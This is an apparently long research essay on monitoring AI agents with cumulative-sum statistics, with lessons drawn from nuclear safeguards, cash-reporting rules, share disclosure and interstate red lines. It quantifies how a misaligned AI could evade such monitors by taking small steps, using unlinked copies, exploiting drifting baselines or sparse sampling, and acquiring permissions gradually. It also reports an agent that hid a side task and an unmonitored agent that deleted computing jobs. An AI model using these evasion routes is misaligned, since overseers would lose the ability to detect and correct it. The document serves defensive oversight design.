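No other method can do much better than Page's. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that simple rules of this type come close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal in this sense. If G is the average number of actions between false alarms, the delay is about

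**2 ln(G) / m²**

The formula comes from comparing how likely each score would be with and without the change. The natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of those two likelihoods measures the evidence in the score. After a shift of m, each action adds m²/2 on average. To keep false alarms G actions apart, the monitor has to wait until the evidence adds up to about ln(G). The formula divides ln(G) by m²/2.

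Halving the shift quadruples the delay. JMP's figures nearly follow this rule, with the delay rising from 10 to 38 to 139 as the shift falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

Now suppose that an action's gain is proportional to its effect on the score, so that a shift of m gains the AI m units. Its total gain before the alarm is m times the delay, or 2 ln(G)/m. With G = 10,000, that is 18 units at a shift of 1 and 184 units at a shift of 0.1. Smaller steps bring a larger total, so evidence alone doesn't limit what the AI can gain.

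Time does put a limit on it. If the AI has only T actions, the largest shift that escapes detection for that long is the one whose delay equals T. Solving for m and multiplying by T gives a total of

**√(2T ln(G))**

For T = G = 10,000, this is about 430 units, or 0.043 per action. The total grows with the square root of time, so an AI that acts for four times as long can take only twice as much.

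If the monitor discards its evidence every 100 actions, the limit grows in proportion to the number of actions instead of its square root. The monitor allows about 43 units in each stretch of 100, so the total over 10,000 actions is about 4,300, ten times the limit for a monitor that keeps all its evidence.

Both totals are upper estimates, because the formula is accurate only when the delay is much shorter than the gap between false alarms, and in this example the two are equal. With a standard correction, the average delay for a shift of 0.043 is about 1,800 actions, during which the AI takes about 75 units. The correction also reduces the advantage of a long memory when false alarms are common. If the AI keeps to the steady pace that gains it the most before the first alarm, and the operator has tuned the sum to that pace, the AI takes about 77 units on average with full memory and about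 150 with resets every 100 actions. With one false alarm per million actions, which a large company might need, the figures rise to about 770 and 9,600.

These corrected totals stay finite partly because some alarms go off by chance. Even an AI whose steps leave no trace in the scores faces an alarm every G actions on average, and a thorough investigation would find what it has taken. Chance alarms don't provide this protection if engineers dismiss them after a quick look.

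An overseer can also make the AI's access expire. If access lapses after 100 actions unless someone renews it, the AI never holds more than it gained in its last 100 actions. The table gives the most it could hold at any moment under this rule, using the simpler formula with T = G = 10,000.

| | AI keeps its holdings | Holdings lapse after 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor keeps its memory | 430 | 4 |
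| Monitor starts afresh every 100 actions | 4,300 | 43 |

It is best to reset the AI's holdings, such as its permissions, and keep the monitor's memory. Many companies probably do the reverse, because permissions tend to last until someone withdraws them, while a typical monitor starts each session with no record of the last. Making permissions expire achieves little, though, if reviewers renew them all automatically. A cap on total holdings would work even when the monitor's scores are uninformative.

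### Does memory help in practice?

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on simulated conversations in which a user split a harmful task into innocuous requests, typically seven. A monitor that read only the current message flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that read the whole conversation so far flagged 96%. Both were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a company that handles many conversations.

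The monitors often raised the alarm at the wrong time. The full-history monitor's first flag came between the first harmful action and the end of the task in only 17% of harmful conversations, compared with 50% for the best design. Most of the mistimed flags came before any harmful action. An early warning is better than a late one, but a reviewer who investigates will find nothing wrong yet and may dismiss it.

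Seeing a longer history may not be enough for a monitor unless it also adds up the evidence. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over many changes to a program. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, while a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. This is the closest experiment to the case of a misaligned AI, because the hidden task was the agent's and not a user's.

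### Linking actions across sessions and copies

A running total only works if the monitor can link the actions that belong together. Failing to link copies of a model has the same effect as forgetting past evidence. If a hundred copies each take small amounts and the monitor keeps a separate total for each, the upper limit on what they take together is a hundred times the limit for one copy, but only ten times if the monitor adds all their scores together.

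Pooling can also hide a single misbehaving copy. If one copy in a hundred misbehaves, the other 99 add only noise, and by the formula the pooled total takes a hundred times as long to reveal the misbehavior as that copy's own total. An overseer therefore needs both a pooled total and a separate total for each copy.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested linking on hacking tasks that an attacker had divided among many user accounts. Their monitor groups similar sessions and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the group's sessions together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms (1.47% of harmless conversations), and caught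 them about 30% earlier. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught more than 80%. A lower catch rate would be expected when more harmless activity dilutes the evidence.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. One weakness was that ambiguous cases stayed in its memory too long and kept setting off false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and ranking the stored evidence by how suspicious it was, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide some of it. A cumulative monitor thus needs both a long memory and rules about what to remember.

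These attackers were people who could open new accounts at will. A company watching its own agents has an easier job in one respect, because it issues their accounts and can label every copy of an agent. It still has to recognise when two actions contribute to the same result. *Back to Basics* (2026) does this by linking steps that involve the same file, package or outside resource, for example when one step writes a file and a later one runs it. For the cloud agent, a similar monitor would link a request for access to an archive with a later request for storage to copy it to.

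AI companies already link some activity across interactions. *Clio* (2024), a system that Anthropic built to summarise and group conversations, has found coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a companion system for individual users. It condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), then summarises hundreds of these summaries together. Clicking a button on a website could be routine software testing or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and only the overall pattern distinguishes the two. A single score per interaction would lose that information. Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred.

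### Adding up unlike actions

The 430 units measure suspicion, so they track how much the AI has gained only if larger gains look proportionally more suspicious, which is often untrue. For example, permission to edit a monitor's logs could look like routine maintenance but be worth more to a misaligned AI than a year of extra storage.

The monitor could count gains directly, but there is no obvious common unit for $60 of storage and access to the payroll. Weighting each gain by how much it weakens the overseer would require judgment, and the monitor would undercount any gain whose weight was set too low.

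Keeping separate totals for money, access, computing power and delegated decisions is simpler. More totals mean more false alarms, so with ten totals, each needs a gap between false alarms ten times as long to keep the overall rate the same. For G = 10,000, this raises ln(G) from 9.2 to 11.5, which lengthens the formula's delay by only a quarter. A plan spread evenly over all ten would show up more weakly in each, so it helps to keep a combined total as well.

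### Scores that carry no information

A cumulative monitor can add up weak evidence only if the individual scores contain some. If the AI's steps look exactly like honest ones, as the cloud agent's requests may, m is zero and remembering more steps doesn't help.

The monitor can also be slow to catch a real shift that is smaller than k. With k = 0.5, actions that average 0.25 still tend to lower the sum, so only a chance run of higher values will trigger the alarm. At this shift, doubling the threshold h from 5 to 10 lengthens the average delay from about 140 actions to about 2,000. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that studies of badly tuned sums usually assume that the sum still rises after the change, so their reassuring results don't cover this case. Adding a second sum with a much smaller k would help, but it would cause a few more false alarms or require a slightly higher threshold.

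Improving the scores would help more than improving how the monitor adds them up, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, m. Doubling m for the same behaviour would cut the delay by three quarters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes how a model can learn to approximate the ideal score, the log-likelihood ratio used in Page's theory. But the training needs examples of both good and bad behaviour, and the bad examples would have to come from an AI patiently pursuing a goal through small steps, which nobody has documented.

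*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitor keeps a cumulative sum of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. It can therefore detect kinds of trouble that nobody anticipated, but a new project or a software update is also surprising and can cause a false alarm.

### A baseline that stays fixed

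All of these calculations compare the AI's behaviour with a fixed baseline. Many monitoring systems update their baseline automatically, because normal behaviour changes as a company grows. A baseline that updates this way can shift along with the AI's behaviour, hiding the change that the monitor is supposed to detect.

Suppose the baseline is the average of the last 100 scores, and the AI's scores rise by an average of 0.001 standard deviations per action. After 10,000 actions, the scores are about 10 standard deviations above where they started. But the baseline lags only about 50 actions behind, so on average the latest score is never more than about 0.05 standard deviations above it. With a fixed baseline, the monitor would have raised an alarm long before then.

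The baseline should therefore come from a period that people have checked, and it should change only when someone decides to change it. The old version should stay on file so that a reviewer can compare current behaviour with that of a year ago. Legitimate growth will then set off some alarms, and someone will have to decide each time whether the growth was intended. If the AI was already misaligned during the baseline period, the monitor would treat that level of misbehaviour as normal and detect only an increase. Taking the baseline from a different, well-understood model doing the same job would reduce this risk.

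Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, considers how to detect a change when the baseline is only partly known. The usual approach fixes how often false alarms may occur and then minimises the detection delay. Mei also considers fixing the acceptable delay and then minimising false alarms. That may suit an overseer who can say how much loss is tolerable but doesn't know exactly what normal behaviour looks like.

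The simple theory also treats each score as independent of the earlier ones. But an agent's actions come in bursts. One difficult project can produce fifty unusual requests in a row, which a sum would treat as fifty separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing each score with the score expected from the earlier ones, which would reduce false alarms of this kind.

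### What the monitor sees and keeps

A monitor that scores only a sample of actions reacts more slowly. If it scores one action in 500, a delay of 38 scored actions means a delay of about 19,000 actions overall. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, reports that its internal monitors covered all traffic of some kinds but as little as 0.02% of others. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another incident, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because no monitoring record exists. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company later expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

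When scoring every action is too expensive, the cumulative sum can determine how many the monitor scores. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes sampling at a constant, modest rate until the sum raises an alarm, then collecting data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or someone stops the process. A monitor for an AI agent would start scoring every action at the first alarm. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but the first stage is still slow to raise an alarm if its sampling rate is very low.

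Privacy rules limit how long the records last. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements had promised zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic made this change because some campaigns are visible only across many requests, according to its risk report, which adds that the company had caught several attacks that used stolen accounts only by looking at activity over time. Customers objected to losing zero retention, and Anthropic developed an alternative in which they store the monitoring data themselves or with an approved cloud provider. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this alternative entered public beta in November 2026.

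Thirty days of transcripts would cover only about 220 of the cloud agent's thousand requests. But Page's method doesn't need the old requests, because the next value of S depends only on the previous value and the latest score. A company could delete every transcript on schedule and keep one number per agent for years, but it couldn't then rescore old actions with a better monitor or link them in new ways. Engineers investigating an alarm would also have only the last 30 days of transcripts, so most of the evidence of a slow campaign could already be gone. A permanent list of what each agent received, and when, would supply much of the missing evidence without storing any conversations.

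## How have running totals worked for nuclear material, cash and company shares?

Nuclear inspectors, banks and stock markets have kept running totals for decades, because the people they deal with might divide a large gain into small ones. A state could remove plutonium from a factory a few grams at a time, a drug dealer could deposit cash in small amounts, and an investor could buy control of a company gradually. Their mixed results are the closest thing to a track record for running totals.

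### Plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It measures material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. A state could take a significant quantity all at once, which is called abrupt diversion, or in a series of small amounts between two stocktakings, which is called protracted diversion.

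To look for either kind, inspectors compare the plant's records with what is physically there:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg and ships 610 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 87 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. For items that can be counted, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other number means a mistake or a theft. For powders and liquids it is rarely zero, because instruments are inexact and material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA also keeps a running total of these differences over successive periods. Its glossary lists a concealment method called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which someone takes plutonium and lets the loss pass as measurement error.

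In a large plant, that error is big enough to hide a lot. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, goes back over a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990. It concerns Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller's result implies that about 7,480 kg of plutonium would pass through annually. With a measurement error of 1%, or about 75 kg, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in a yearly account is

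3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg = 246 kg

Inspectors have to limit both false alarms and missed losses. If they want a false alarm in no more than 5% of years, they can't react until the shortfall exceeds 123 kg, which is 1.645 times the typical measurement error. A real loss then has to be twice as large, about 246 kg or 3.29 times the typical error, to have a 95% chance of crossing that threshold. That is more than 30 significant quantities.

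Under this rule, the theft of 8 kg in a year would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. Even a theft of 100 kg would go undetected more than half the time.

### Counting more often

A shorter accounting period helps because less plutonium passes through the plant in a week than in a year. With 50 working weeks a year, about 150 kg would pass through each week, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. Miller found that weekly stocktakings could detect an abrupt diversion of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking takes about a week and involves cleaning out the equipment, so a plant couldn't do one every week. Near-real-time accounting avoids this problem by estimating how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs. Inspectors can then apply a sequential test, such as Page's cumulative sum, to the series of results.

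This works much better against a fast thief than a slow one. Suppose the 1.5 kg error is the only one that matters, it varies independently from week to week, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. If someone takes 8 kg in a single week, a weekly check catches it about 99% of the time. If the thief spreads the same 8 kg evenly over the year, the weekly errors add up to about 10.6 kg, and even a test designed for steady theft catches it only about 19% of the time. Detection is even less likely if the errors aren't independent. An instrument that reads 1% too high every week produces an error of 75 kg by the end of the year, and the chance of detection falls to about 6%. Careful calibration can therefore matter more than frequent counting for detecting slow theft.

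Progress since 1990 has been uneven. The IAEA's standard figure for measurement error at such plants was still 1% in 2001, according to Lyman. Inspectors introduced near-real-time accounting at Tokai, an older Japanese plant, in 1991, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). The results needed regular interpretation, partly because the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors. At Rokkasho, inspectors planned to check the material in process about every ten days.

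### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

In January 2003, Japan's government announced that the Tokai plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was nearly 3% of the total and about 25 significant quantities. Averaged over 25 years, it comes to about 8 kg a year, so a typical year's shortfall would have been close to one significant quantity. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, makes the general point that yearly amounts below the limit can add up to more than the limit.

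Two months later, the government cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities.

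Theft probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The expected amount came from calculations about the reactors, and such calculations are often inaccurate. The IAEA had also sampled the liquid waste itself and found that the operator was measuring it wrongly, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency remained confident that nobody had diverted anything, but the accounts alone could not have established that.

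An accident at Thorp, a plant at Sellafield in England, is a clearer test because investigators later found out where the material went. A pipe leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium onto the floor of a sealed area. The staff who kept the material accounts noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, some eight months after the leak began, and took another month to confirm the cause. The accounts gave the first warning, ahead of the safety instruments, several of which were broken. But eight months is a long time for a system that was supposed to work in near real time, and a thief would also have tried to hide the loss.

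Detection didn't always lead to prompt action either. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, most of it presumably stuck inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the plutonium inside. The operator resisted until an American pressure group publicised the dispute. The cleanup then cost $100 million and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

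### Why inspectors also use seals and cameras

According to Ehinger and Johnson, the planners at Rokkasho always knew that measurement could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity. They therefore added more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and on-site inspectors.

An account can reveal only that material is missing, and only if the loss is larger than the measurement error. A camera can reveal that someone opened a container or used an unusual route, however little they took. Seals let inspectors count containers of powder. Once an inspector has measured and sealed a container, later inspectors can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again, so the measurement error stops growing.

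Ehinger and Johnson advise that a plant's operator should normally declare its figures before receiving the inspectors', because an operator who saw the inspectors' figures first could adjust its own to match.

Reviewing footage from extra cameras takes a great deal of inspectors' time, and Ehinger and Johnson conclude that well-trained people on site were the most valuable resource. Lyman's more serious objection is that Rokkasho's safeguards depend on cooperation, although inspections matter most when cooperation breaks down. The designers credited the safeguards' success to full cooperation from the operator and the state, and the IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator.

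### Cash

American banks must report anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The Treasury set this limit in 1972. In 1987 it required banks to add up a person's transactions over the day, including those at different branches, so three deposits of $4,000 also trigger a report.

The total resets each day. Someone who deposited $9,900 on each of 250 business days would pay in nearly $2.5 million in a year without triggering one of these reports. Congress therefore made it a crime, called structuring, to split transactions in order to avoid a report. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax service, explains that the government must prove the person split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and intended to avoid a report.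 It doesn't matter over what period the transactions took place or where the money came from. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the person must also have known that splitting was illegal, but Congress then removed that requirement.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the auditors who work for Congress, counts about 167 million of the daily reports over ten years. Law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through the main government portal. That figure leaves out use through agencies' internal systems, and investigators can see some details without opening a report. In a survey, an estimated 91% of agencies said the reports were important to their work, but 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with the separate reports that banks file on suspicious activity.

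The reports may be most useful because they change how criminals behave. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the limit and try to stay under it, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year between 2019 and 2023. A well-known limit can therefore help even if nobody reads most of the reports, as long as somebody is looking for people who avoid it.

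Inflation has made the limit much stricter than Congress and the Treasury intended. A limit with the same value as in 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. Lawmakers from both parties pressed for an increase in July 2026 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department might raise the limits and also consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Lighter checks on long-standing customers would mostly benefit honest people, but a criminal could also qualify for them by waiting. A company that relaxed its checks on an AI after a year of good behaviour would be taking the same risk.

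### When the pattern is innocent

IRS investigators used the structuring law to seize money from people whose deposits fitted the pattern. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a sample of these cases. Of the 278 investigations where it could determine the source of the money, 91% involved legally earned funds, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 such cases.

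Some of these people had probably broken the structuring law, since avoiding the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Others may have had ordinary reasons. For example, a shop might deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance doesn't cover more cash than that on the premises. Investigators had trouble telling the difference because they usually seized the money before interviewing the owner. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered it.

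In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money in structuring cases except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Congress wrote a similar restriction into law in 2019.

### Company shares

Share disclosure rules count an investor's total holding, so the total does not reset overnight. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the holding and, if seeking influence, any plans for the company. This applies however small each purchase is. Someone who buys 0.1% of a company every week reaches 5% after 50 weeks. People who agree to act together count as one investor.

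The weakness is the delay between crossing the 5% threshold and disclosing it. For decades, investors who wanted influence had ten days to file and could keep buying in the meantime. Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013), in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, found that activist hedge funds held a median stake of 6.3% when they filed. Some investors took much more. Elon Musk passed 5% of Twitter in mid-March 2022 and had more than 9% when he disclosed the stake on April 4, eleven days after the deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later alleged in a lawsuit that the late filing had saved Musk at least $150 million, because shareholders sold without knowing about the stake. Musk disputed the case. In October 2023, before it sued, the SEC shortened the deadline for such filings to five business days.

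Investors can also build a stake through contracts that the running total leaves out. In October 2008 the carmaker Porsche revealed that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares, along with options tied to another 31.5%. German law had not required it to disclose such options. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20%, so very few shares were left to trade, and Volkswagen's share price briefly multiplied. Britain and Germany have since extended their disclosure rules to cover similar contracts.

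Britain adds a much stronger measure. Anyone whose holding reaches 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy all the other shares, in cash, for at least the highest price they paid in the previous year. A holder with between 30% and 50% who buys any more must do the same. Even a tiny purchase can trigger the full obligation, so nobody has to judge whether that purchase is worth challenging, and the buyer pays. Investors respond by stopping just short of 30%. In 2018 the retailer Sports Direct raised its stake in the department store chain Debenhams to 29.7%. This gave it a lot of influence but not yet control, and the other shareholders knew about the stake.

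Australia has a similar limit at 20% but lets holders add up to 3 percentage points every six months. An investor can therefore go from 20% to more than half of a company in a little over five years without making an offer to all shareholders. The allowance is convenient for honest investors, but it permits the gradual takeover that the limit would otherwise prevent.

### Which of these advantages AI oversight has

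| | Plutonium | Cash | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people count | Kilograms in a plant | Cash in or out, per person | Votes held |
| Period | Between stocktakings, and over several periods | One business day | No limit |
| What triggers action | A shortfall too large to be measurement error | More than $10,000, or signs of splitting | 5% for disclosure in the US; 30% for a bid in Britain |
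| Main weakness | The error can exceed many bombs' worth | Honest people can fit the pattern | Late filing and uncounted assets |

Running totals work best when people can measure the quantity exactly. Overseers of AI can do this for money, computing power and the number of access rights, which are easier to measure than plutonium. But access rights, unlike votes, differ greatly in value, and trust and influence have no unit. Some AI laws set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, but not for what the model acquires later.

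A running total also requires knowing whose actions to add together. Banks check identities, though each bank mostly sees only its own customers, and rules on company shares combine the holdings of people who act together. A company can add up its own agents' actions by labelling their accounts, but this fails if the agents use other people's logins, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. If a model works for many companies, probably nobody keeps a combined total of its actions.

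AI overseers can get an independent count of what an agent holds, but they can easily lose it. The IAEA found the operator's mistake at Tokai by taking its own samples, while Musk was able to file late because investors report their own holdings. A cloud provider's records of bills and permissions are independent of the agent until the agent gains the power to edit them. An overseer should first ask the agent what it holds, then compare its answer with those records.

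AI oversight mostly lacks a penalty for the pattern itself, like the law against structuring or the mandatory bid. A company could treat several requests with one purpose as a single request for the combined amount, and count splitting them as a violation even if each part was small enough to pass. Honest agents will often fit this pattern, so the first response should be a question or a brief suspension. The tax service caused much of the harm by taking the money before asking questions.

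The company in the cloud example could start by keeping accounts as a nuclear plant does. If its agent began with 50 permissions, gained 400 and lost 30, it should now have 420. If a scan finds 423, three are unaccounted for. Permissions can be counted exactly, so measurement error can't explain the difference, and even one unexplained permission would be worth investigating.

This balance would be zero for the agent in the example, because it requested every permission and the company recorded every approval. Only a limit on the total would catch the buildup. If the company required engineers to review all of an agent's access once it passed 100 systems, an agent that started with 50 and gained four a day would trigger a review after about 13 working days, instead of going five months without one.

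## Where should tripwires be placed, and how clear should they be?

An engineer could justify requiring a review when an agent goes beyond 100 systems, but a limit of 90 or 120 would be just as defensible. When the agent asks for its 101st system, a review over one more will seem fussy, and somebody may raise the limit instead. States have the same problem with the lines they draw against each other, and research on which of those lines fail is a useful guide to where an overseer should place a tripwire.

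### Four weaknesses of a red line

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) treats a crisis as a contest in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for ways to gain without crossing them. A line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, with nothing to set it apart from the points on either side; imprecise, leaving room to disagree about where it runs; incomplete, leaving open another route to the same gain; or unverifiable, so that the defender can't tell whether anyone has crossed it.

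| Weakness | A rule for the cloud agent that has it |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Review the agent's access at 100 systems |
| Imprecise | The agent must not hold "excessive" access |
| Incomplete | Cap the agent's own permissions, but ignore accounts it shares |
| Unverifiable | The agent may read customer data only for billing, with no log of what it reads |

Altman's two case studies are the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis. In 1948 the United States, Britain and France occupied the western half of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Both sides understood that firing on the other's troops could start a war. In June the Soviets cut the roads, railways and waterways to the western sectors and blamed "technical difficulties", according to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*. The western red line was incomplete because it covered an attack but not a closed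 road. The western powers would have had to use force first to reopen the road, and Washington rejected a proposal to send an armed convoy.

The Soviet blockade was incomplete too. Soviet troops could close a road by standing on it, but they couldn't stop aircraft without starting a war, as American Heritage's *Time Machine* points out. The western powers supplied West Berlin by air until the Soviet Union gave up the blockade in May 1949.

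In Cuba, the trouble was mostly an imprecise limit and poor verification. On September 4, 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles or other significant offensive weapons on the island. Soviet officials replied that everything they sent was defensive. They shipped the missiles in secret, and American aircraft didn't photograph the launch sites until mid-October. Even after the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles, the two sides argued for weeks about whether its bombers in Cuba were also offensive. Kennedy's warning also came late, since the first missiles were already on their way. An overseer who sets a limit only when an AI is close to it may also be too late.

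Altman finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries' main territories or a place with an unclear border. That is a high share, given that most land is well inside a settled border. But most of these cases were single seizures. Only a few states in that period have repeatedly taken land from the same rival in peacetime, as several have in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The finding is therefore better evidence about where states try to seize land than about how often they return to take more.

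Gaps in a line also matter less if the defender is willing to respond anyway. Altman argued in a 2018 article that states outflank red lines or exploit their gray areas. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* applies that argument to India and Pakistan, neither of which is reluctant to use force. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir without firing a shot. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan lost its gains, partly because of American diplomacy.

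### Lines that both sides find obvious

Schelling thought the most durable limits are those both sides would pick out without discussing them, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between none and some. "No gas" is a simple rule for a war because the two sides don't have to agree on how much is allowed, or against whom.

The same reasoning favours rules such as "the agent never approves its own requests" or "the agent has no access to payroll". The first violation stands out, and nobody has to explain why it matters more than earlier ones, since there are none. Even a small exception removes this advantage, because once the agent can read one payroll file, people have to decide how many more it should be able to read.

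An obvious line may still be in the wrong place. Foreign Affairs' *A Redline for Iran?* (2021) asks which Iranian nuclear advances the United States should threaten force to prevent. The work that turns enriched uranium into a usable weapon is closest to what the United States fears, but hard to detect because inspectors don't track it. Inspectors can measure enrichment much better, but a state can enrich a lot of uranium without building a bomb. An overseer of AI faces a similar choice. Permissions are easy to count, but the main worry is whether the AI could resist correction, which nobody can measure well.

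Where no obvious line exists, people can try to create one. In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, Maass proposes that international law define "gray zone aggression", meaning hostile acts such as sabotage, cyberattacks and the use of proxy forces that stay below the threshold of war. States would then criminalize the specific methods and share intelligence and police work across borders. A definition wouldn't stop anyone by itself, but it would give the victims a shared basis for responding, so they wouldn't have to argue each time about whether the latest act counted.

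States may never agree on such a definition, and many would be reluctant to outlaw methods they use themselves. A company's task is much easier because it writes its own rules. It can ban split requests before any agent makes one.

### Alarms and barriers

A military tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker would have to fight it. The force is too weak to win, but losing it is supposed to commit the defender to a larger war. The standard example is the American garrison in Cold War Berlin. Soviet or East German troops could have defeated it easily, but in Schelling's account, the soldiers' deaths would have drawn the United States into the conflict (discussed in *Tripped Up About Tripwires*, Poast, Reiter and Hodges, 2021).

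In the 2018 lecture slides, Altman calls tripwires "often the best policy tool" against faits accomplis and says the lack of a Japanese one on the disputed Senkaku Islands is a serious vulnerability. He also warns that stationing troops can itself be a provocation, and that an ally's soldiers may not be enough. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, likewise praises Sweden for putting a small force on the island of Gotland as a cheap way to show that it would fight for the place. This is harder to do on an uninhabited island or in a mountain pass. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), attributes the deterrent effect of tripwires to nationalism, which makes it hard for the defender to back down once its soldiers are involved.

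*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues against relying on a small force to deter an attack. Such a force probably can't stop an attacker from taking what it wants and digging in, and its soldiers' deaths may not be enough to bring the country that sent them into the war. Reiter and Poast argue that troops sent to deter an attack should be able to shift the local balance of power themselves. In one of their examples, North Korea did not invade the South in 1949 while American combat troops were still there. The United States withdrew them by the middle of that year, leaving about 500 advisers, and the North invaded in June 1950.

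None of this evidence is conclusive. North Korea also gained Soviet support and a stronger army between 1949 and 1950. The Soviet Union never seized West Berlin, but The Japan Times' *Berlin airlift anniversary raises thorny geopolitical questions* (2019) gives much of the credit to the threat of nuclear war, so it is hard to tell how much the garrison helped.

The first of Reiter and Poast's objections applies strongly to AI. If a software alarm only sends an email, the agent keeps whatever it has just taken. Maass's preference for denial, which means blocking a gain instead of punishing it later, is also much easier to follow in software. A state would have to garrison a whole border, but a company can set its permission system to hold certain requests until a person decides on them. The main drawback is that legitimate work has to wait too, so it makes sense to block the few kinds of steps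 that would do the most harm and use alarms for the rest.

### Should the AI know where the limits are?

Some strategists think vague limits deter better than clear ones. A commentary in The Hill holds up President Eisenhower as a model for avoiding explicit red lines when China threatened Taiwan and the Soviet Union pressured Berlin, since explicit threats can lock both sides into a war neither wants. Sinovets (2023) argues in *Fifty shades of red* that the ambiguity of Russia's nuclear red lines has made others more cautious.

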